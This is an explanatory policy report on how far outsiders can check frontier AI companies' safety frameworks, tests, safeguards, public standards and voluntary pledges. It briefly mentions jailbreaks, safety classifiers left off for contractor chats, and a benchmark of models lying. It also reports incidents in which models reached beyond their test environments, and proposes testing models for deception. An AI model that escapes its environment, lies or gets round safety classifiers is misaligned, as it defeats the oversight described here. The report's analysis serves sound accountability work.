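# Can outsiders verify AI companies' safety commitments? Internal controls, public standards and disclosure rules

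## What does an AI company's safety framework contain, and what does it leave out?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which severe risks it tracks in its models, how it tests for them, and what it will do when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The company writes the framework itself and applies it to its own products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its framework the Preparedness Framework.

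METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and companies began publishing frameworks that September. More followed after sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

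A framework is a general policy, so details about a particular model appear in other documents. A system card, which a company publishes with a model, describes the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report is a company's periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, and some companies remove passages before publishing it.

### What frameworks have in common

Most frameworks are sets of if-then rules that link risk thresholds to controls. A risk threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards or halt. Controls are specific measures that reduce a risk, such as access rules, output filters or monitoring systems. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Companies mostly describe thresholds in words, though METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark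 scores.

METR sorted the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine elements and counted how many companies include each.

| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it) | 11 |
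| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out the model's full abilities | 7 |

The bottom row is more important than its position suggests, because a test that underestimates a model can keep it from reaching the threshold that triggers the rest of the framework. Five of the twelve companies make no commitment on this point.

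A count like this records only whether a commitment exists. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, tried to measure how substantial the commitments are. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. They acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young field. But a company that matched its peers' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the standard isn't the only reason the scores are low. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. The frameworks rely heavily on words like "severe" and "acceptable", usually with no measurable condition attached. The scores cover only the documents,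 and a company's practice may be better or worse than its text.

### One threshold, from definition to release

Anthropic's rules on biological and chemical weapons show how the parts of a safety framework work together. The company applied them to Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026, and to Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9.

Anthropic publishes the wording of both thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence now keeps most groups from developing new weapons. Anthropic can change the wording. In the version METR quoted in December 2025, the upper threshold concerned a substantial boost to the weapons programs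 of moderately resourced states. By August 2026 Anthropic had revised its threshold for novel weapons, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the update.

The test results for Opus 5.5 rely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, a model three weeks older. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains the tests most clearly. For some tests, specialists tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight equal to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell plans by plant-disease specialists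 from plans by generalists.

Other tests are automated, and Anthropic published cut-offs as well as scores for the tests relevant to CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where anything above 0.80 counts as notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which experts averaged 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies. It met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, and the lowest level of concern requires meeting them for all ten. There were two further tests for CB-2, one of which compares the model with 57 human participants on an RNA design problem.

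Anthropic publishes the names of the tests, the scoring scales and many of the results. It keeps the test material and the experts' sessions with the model private. It also doesn't release the "helpful-only" version of the model, which has its safety training removed. Anthropic used this version for much of the work because the normal version tends to refuse.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

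Anthropic finds it hard to settle with confidence from such numbers whether its recent models have crossed the CB-1 line, and treats them as having done so. Its CB-2 verdict is a matter of judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2, including few new ideas, poor strategic judgment, and mistakes that take expertise to catch. These reasons are plausible, but they are not measurements, and some of the evidence points to the opposite verdict. If generalists with the model can nearly match specialists, the model is already replacing some expertise, though perhaps not the rare kind that CB-2 is about. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in the card for an earlier model, Mythos 5, calling its CB-2 verdict "a much less clear judgment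 than for previous models".

Mowshowitz, who reviews these system cards as they appear, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2. But he asks what score would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the verdict on the previous model depended on labor-intensive tests with human participants. OpenAI's framework has two similar thresholds, "High" and "Critical", and its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card places that model, which specializes in biology, between them.

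Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of the outside testers that had access to the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. But METR (2026) looked at whether the model speeds up AI research, and states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. Anthropic reached the biology verdict itself, and has made public its reasons but no record of the discussion behind them.

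Anthropic lists five safeguards for models that count as CB-1: real-time classifiers, access controls for users exempt from the classifiers, a bug bounty with threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), and security against theft of the model's weights. The classifiers are smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead.

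Models with the same risk classification can have safeguards of different strictness. Anthropic treated both Claude Opus 5 and the later Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, yet gave Opus 5 lighter biology safeguards. Safeguards can also change after release. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company announces some changes of this kind but keeps the settings themselves private.

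Outsiders can still see some of the effects. The biosecurity group SecureBio regularly tests leading models on 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of harmless and near-boundary questions on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while still refusing about 99% of hazardous prompts. SecureBio traced the shift to blocks outside the model, which suggests that Anthropic changed its filters.

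The last step is release. Opus 5.5 went on general sale with the expanded biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable 5.2, the version of the November model with strong safeguards, while organizations in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic publishes the terms but shares its decisions on individual applications only with the applicants.

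### What stays inside

Anthropic's five groups of safeguards are headings. The itemized set of controls a company applies under such headings can be called its control list, and companies usually keep it internal. An entry might give the score at which a classifier blocks a request, or name the staff who can access the model's weights. Companies rarely publish these filter settings and security configurations, their test questions, or records of who decided what and who objected. They have obvious reasons to withhold some of this, because published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, and attackers can use a published filter setting to work out how far they can go without being blocked.

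Companies sometimes show outside reviewers material that they don't publish. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR therefore had much more information than the public does, but all of it came from Anthropic.

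### Five kinds of claim

Most of what a company tells outsiders about its safety work is a claim of one of these kinds, roughly in order of how hard it is to check:

1. A document contains a certain statement.
2. The company followed a certain procedure.
3. A test gave a certain result.
4. A safeguard works.
5. The company would stop if a model crossed a threshold.

Anyone can quickly confirm that Anthropic's card puts Opus 5.5 below CB-2. The only real work is keeping old versions of companies' documents, because companies revise them. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification.

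Procedures are harder to verify because the evidence is internal. Anthropic reports that it ran its automated CB-2 tests on the final version of Mythos 5.1 and took several other scores from an earlier version. Readers have to trust this account, but someone with access to dated logs could confirm whether each step happened. A compliance review makes this kind of check, assessing whether a company followed its own framework but not whether the framework is good enough.

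Logs are not enough to verify a test result, because the score depends on how the tester ran the test. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test with images. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one, reversing their order. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter for CB-1, which seems fair, but they show that a proper check would need the questions, the settings and the helpful-only model. Public benchmarks are an exception to the order of difficulty, because anyone can run them on a released model without seeing company records.

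Testing can show that a safeguard fails, but it can't fully establish that the safeguard will stop every future attempt to get around it. SecureBio's 99% covers prompts that its own experts wrote, and an attacker would write different ones. The safeguard also has to be switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing the public product. They know about it because Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report.

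A company's promise to halt a model's development or release is a prediction about what its leaders will do when halting is expensive. Past conduct would be the best evidence, but there is little of it in biology because Anthropic has placed Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 all below the CB-2 threshold. The company also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it can change the threshold. According to METR, Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as large as a pause, and don't make clear who has the final say. A company with that wording could continue past its own threshold without violating its framework.

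## Are there public standards to measure a company's controls against?

If a company chooses its own thresholds and can reword them, outsiders learn little from its compliance with them. A public standard, a published set of requirements that another body wrote, would give them an independent point of comparison. Several already apply to AI companies, but they mostly cover how a company manages its work and protects its computers, and none limits how dangerous a model may be.

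A process standard requires an organization to have a procedure, while a performance standard requires it to reach a certain level of performance. A rule that restaurants must log their refrigerators' temperatures is a process standard, and a rule that the refrigerators must stay below 5°C is a performance standard. A restaurant that only has to keep a log can comply even if its refrigerator is at 12°C. Similarly, an AI company can comply with a process standard by running every test in its procedures, then release the model whatever the results.

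### What the existing standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, consists almost entirely of requirements for how an organization manages AI. Accredited firms certify organizations against it. To pass, a company needs an AI policy, named responsibilities, a method for assessing risks, internal audits and regular management reviews. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can omit any of them if it justifies the omission in writing. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a cautious company and a reckless one could both be certified.

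Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft hold certificates for particular services, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The certificate is evidence that an outside firm found a working management system, but not that Anthropic's biology classifiers stop dangerous requests.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is looser still. It is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates for it. It groups good practice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and Microsoft organized its 2024 report on responsible AI around them. NIST states that the framework doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including chemical and biological weapons, and suggests ways to manage them, but it sets no test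 score at which a model would give too much help with such weapons.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, is far more specific. It has more than a thousand entries, on matters from passwords to staff screening, and federal agencies must choose controls from it to protect their systems. Many entries contain blanks. The entry on failed logins, for example, requires a limit on consecutive failed attempts but lets the organization set the number. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, fills in many of the blanks, so an assessor can check a company against a fixed requirement. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services with FedRAMP approval.

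In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI, which select and adapt controls from the catalogue for five situations, including the work of AI developers. The overlays would help an assessor judge how well a company protects a model from theft or tampering. They would be much less useful for judging how much the model could help a malicious customer.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, came closer to a performance standard in 2024 with five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and level 5 should stop the most capable states, spending up to $1 billion on a top-priority operation. A company can't hire a state attacker of that kind to test its defenses, so a claim to have reached level 5 would rest largely on expert judgment.

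Even so, such levels give companies something measurable to cite. Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind's framework at 50% on measurable security targets because it refers to them. Ten of the twelve companies scored zero on that criterion. Amazon scored highest for describing its security measures, partly because it names FIPS 140-2, a federal encryption-device standard that laboratories can test against.

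The newest arrangement combines two private schemes, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on whether a company's controls meet criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' association. The company designs the controls and usually shows the report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI both have SOC 2 reports for their business products. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It comes from AIUC, a startup that also insures agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the joint offering, which includes retesting agents every quarter. Desai has an interest here because he heads Schellman, which certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001.

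A company can change an agent within weeks, so a certificate can quickly become outdated. AIUC-1's quarterly retesting addresses this weakness, and the standard also has requirements on catastrophic misuse. But it certifies the agents businesses use and sets no capability level at which a developer must withhold the underlying model.

### The missing danger threshold

A public danger threshold could be a test score above which a model needs certain safeguards, or a maximum rate at which attackers get past a filter. None of these standards contains either. Frontier AI laws use computing-power limits to determine which developers they cover, and a model can exceed such a limit without being dangerous. The European Union's Code of Practice has companies define their own risk tiers.

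AI companies set very different thresholds for severe harm. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's framework sets its misuse threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's figures are at least ten times higher for casualties and a hundred times higher for economic damage, but no public standard rules out either company's threshold. OpenAI's framework also doesn't make clear what probability of such harm the company would accept.

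The US government has begun to set one threshold, but in secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an executive order from June 2026, instructs agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and deciding when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision, which determines whether the order covers a model, not whether the model is too dangerous to release.

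The government also wrote a voluntary framework for the developers of these models. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked President Trump on September 9 to release it. Outsiders can't hold a company to a threshold they aren't allowed to see, though there may be good reasons to classify the test questions.

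### Scoring frameworks against other industries

With no official standard to use, SaferAI created its own. The 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions about them. Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion covers whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

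Scores range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary approach, with 50% for a structured approach that has important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasoning for each score, so readers can dispute them individually.

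Scores depend heavily on which documents the raters count. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The SaferAI researchers attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments in frameworks, whereas other raters also count system cards and safety research. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores are also becoming outdated, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI scored.

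The companies did much better on some procedures than on measurable levels. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. None scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Procedures aren't uniformly strong, though, and audit is one of the weaker areas. These are the scores for eight of the companies:

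| Company | Overall | Internal audit | External audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver, with overall scores between 10% and 18%, also scored zero on internal audit.

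A zero means only that the framework doesn't mention the practice. Anthropic's ISO certificate requires internal audits of its management system, yet its framework doesn't describe an internal audit function and scored only 25%. Microsoft scored highest because its framework states that it is subject to the company's independent internal audit, though it doesn't make clear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed the procedure.

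The external audits that companies promise also cover less than a reader might expect from the scores. G42 commits to yearly audits of whether it complies with its own framework. Anthropic commits to roughly yearly third-party reviews, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Both check compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. OpenAI promises outside checks of its security controls and stress tests of its safeguards, which come closer to testing whether the protections work, but it doesn't promise an audit of whether it follows its framework as a whole.

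### Who should write the missing standards?

One argument for leaving standards to the companies is that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones, so technologists should lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, has made this argument and considers it a strength of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, that it prescribes so little. Gallagher reports the argument and disputes part of it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

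*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer and Ball among its advisers, gives a fuller version. Governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report therefore backs letting companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify their claims.

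This argument is strong when applied to test methods, since a law that fixed a list of biology tests today would probably be out of date within a year. The argument is much weaker on how much harm is acceptable. AI engineers have no special authority to decide whether a catastrophe starts at one hundred deaths or several thousand, because that isn't a technical question.

Gallagher, whose Midas Project tracks changes to companies' safety policies, also doubts that companies will follow the standards they write. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, on the grounds that the limit didn't apply to coding models. So xAI could still decide which models its numerical standard covered.

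Gallagher prefers the model used in accounting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes the rules for company accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. The board's rule-writers are specialists who don't work for the companies that must follow the rules. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, compulsory fees have funded the board, so it doesn't depend on donations from those companies. A similar board for AI could settle definitions that each company now writes for itself.

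The drawback of a standards board is that it would probably work slowly. The accounting board took about ten years to rewrite its rules on leases, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. AI researchers also still disagree about how to measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon, whereas accountants mostly agree on how to count money. A board could make the decisions that can be made slowly, such as what counts as a severe harm, and leave test methods to a faster body.

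In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body that would do its own testing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit under the SEC that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street and is funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

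Hassabis's body would work in stages:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores high enough on them counts as "Frontier-class".
2. Developers of such models voluntarily submit new ones for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body and federal agencies test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes a condition of release in the United States.

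The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models on the questions. Such frequent updates answer Ball's objection about speed better than a statute could. The last stage would also create a true performance standard, because a model could fail. But Hassabis doesn't propose a pass mark, and the industry would provide most of the money. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts the plan with one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from the first day.

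Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration beforehand and described its reaction as very positive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That support didn't last. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against a standards body, and a draft executive order stalled, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight.

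Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists its likely tasks as setting standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certifying outside auditors. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that it would also define how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, already does. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models.

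Even a purely private authority could be useful. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework appeared to require, and defended the release by saying the framework's wording was ambiguous. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear. Gallagher points out that no independent body existed to settle the matter before release. An authority with agreed definitions could have settled it.

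But the plan lacks the features that make FINRA powerful. Federal law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, and the SEC must approve its rules. The planned authority would have no such overseer, and its founders haven't announced any enforcement powers. An AI company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), argues that outside testing also needs measurement standards and a duty to fix the faults it finds.

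In another approach, a government sets safety outcomes, and licensed private groups called independent verification organizations test whether AI systems meet them. The nonprofit Fathom is the main promoter of this model. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the model separates the builder, the tester and the standard-setter, who are now often the same company.

Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, and Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot in May that gives companies a mark of trust if they pass. Neither state law requires a frontier developer to meet an outside standard. The federal proposals go further, and Fathom compares three of them. The draft bill in the table is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June.

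| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who could stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft bill | CAISI sets safety outcomes | Verification organizations with a CAISI license | A court, at an attorney general's request |
| Anthropic's plan | CAISI sets safety outcomes | Qualified independent evaluators | The government |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI sets only the audit method | An auditor that the developer hires | Nobody outside the company; the government advises |

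The main difference in the table is who sets the standard. If CAISI sets only the audit method, two companies could pass equally rigorous audits against very different definitions of "safe enough". Fathom prefers outcome standards for this reason, and they seem better for outsiders who want to compare companies.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose regulatory markets, which would give private bodies a larger role. The government would again define the outcomes, but it would license and oversee competing private regulators that develop the technical methods for achieving them. These methods can improve as fast as the technology while the required outcomes stay fixed. Competition should also reward regulators that find cheaper or better ways to check a model. But it could equally reward lenient ones, because AI companies would be their customers, so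 the government would have to be willing to revoke licenses.

Both verification organizations and regulatory markets depend on the government's ability to define an outcome precisely. With driverless cars, it can set a maximum accident rate and count the accidents. Measuring AI safety by counting engineered pandemics would mean waiting for the harm to happen, so the government would have to choose a warning sign that testers can measure in advance, such as a score on a biology test. Like Anthropic with CB-2, it would then have to decide how much help is too much, using tests that may soon be out of date.

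## What did companies promise at Seoul and at the White House?

No public standard limits how dangerous a model may be, so outsiders who want to hold a company to commitments it can't rewrite alone must rely mostly on its promises to governments. AI companies made such promises to the Biden White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to President Trump in September 2026. All are voluntary, and none carries a penalty.

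### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI laws and policies.

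Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The company would set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples. It would also describe how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds. If it couldn't keep them below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

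Parts of the Seoul commitments are stricter than the frameworks that companies wrote under them. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but frameworks that define thresholds with words like "severe" are too vague for that. Companies may also change their approach if they explain their reasons publicly, but some have weakened their frameworks without a clear justification.

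The seventh clause, on transparency, matters most to outsiders. Companies promised to be open about how they carry out the first six, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It's unclear whether this test applies to both exceptions or only to the commercial one. If it applies only to the commercial one, any increase in risk, however small, justifies secrecy. Either way, the company itself decides whether an exception applies, and it doesn't have to list what it withheld.

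Companies should still share more detail with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered. That is the US government for Anthropic and OpenAI, the French government for Mistral, and the Chinese government for Zhipu. None of the original sixteen is headquartered in Britain, so the British government can't claim this detail as a home government. The words "as appropriate" also weaken the duty, and the public can't see what a government receives.

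The commitments cover risk assessment "before and during training" as well as before release, again "as appropriate". A company may therefore have something to report before its model exists, which raises the question in the title of Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025). The eighth clause is even weaker, because companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge their risks, frameworks and compliance. A company could satisfy it by explaining that no outsiders are involved.

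### Who met the February 2025 deadline?

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, nine of the sixteen original signatories had published a finished framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI (METR, 2025).

xAI had only a draft, eight pages long according to a TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. It applied only to future models that xAI wasn't yet developing, so it placed no limits on the models people were using. xAI gave itself until May 10 to finish the framework and missed that date too, as Çelebi reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). The final version came out in August.

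The remaining six had no framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published no framework. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. By METR's count, four more companies joined the pledge after the summit. Of these, Magic and NVIDIA published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax did not.

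The pledge required more than publishing a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared each original signatory's public record with every component of the pledge and found that ten of the sixteen fell short on at least one, including Meta, which had published a framework. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. All the companies' thresholds were vague, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

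These grades are one advocacy group's judgment. There are no official grades to compare them with, because the governments gave no one the job of checking, though they already had a reason to consider it. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers had agreed to allow testing of their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

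### How companies did on the 2023 commitments

The Seoul signatories also endorsed a list of current best practices, which closely follows eight commitments that companies had made to the White House a year earlier. Seven companies signed those in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments covered:

- red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses
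- sharing information about risks
- protecting model weights
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- marking AI-generated content
- public reporting
- research on risks to society
- using AI to address society's greatest challenges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Leaks and press reports didn't count.

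The companies scored 53% on average, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%.

Companies scored by far the lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and NVIDIA. But a zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well and have good reason not to say so. Some others on the list mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore a better measure of what outsiders can see than of how secure the weights are. Wang and colleagues accept that security can justify some silence, but think companies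 could probably reveal more without harming themselves.

The 2023 commitments also covered only some models. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 could sign it and have very few obligations. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

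Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledge had changed anything, since a company might have done the same things without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify precisely what counts as fulfillment, fit the kind of company that signs them, and allow the public to verify them. To allow public verification, each company could publish a report after six months on what it had done about each commitment.

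### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which some sources call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon signed both earlier pledges but not this one. The accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments.

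Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
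4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The Seoul commitments focused on how much danger is too much and let companies decide whether outsiders would check. The accord, by contrast, calls for an outside assessment, but none of its four layers includes a risk threshold, a promise to halt or a duty to publish. The auditor reports to the board committee.

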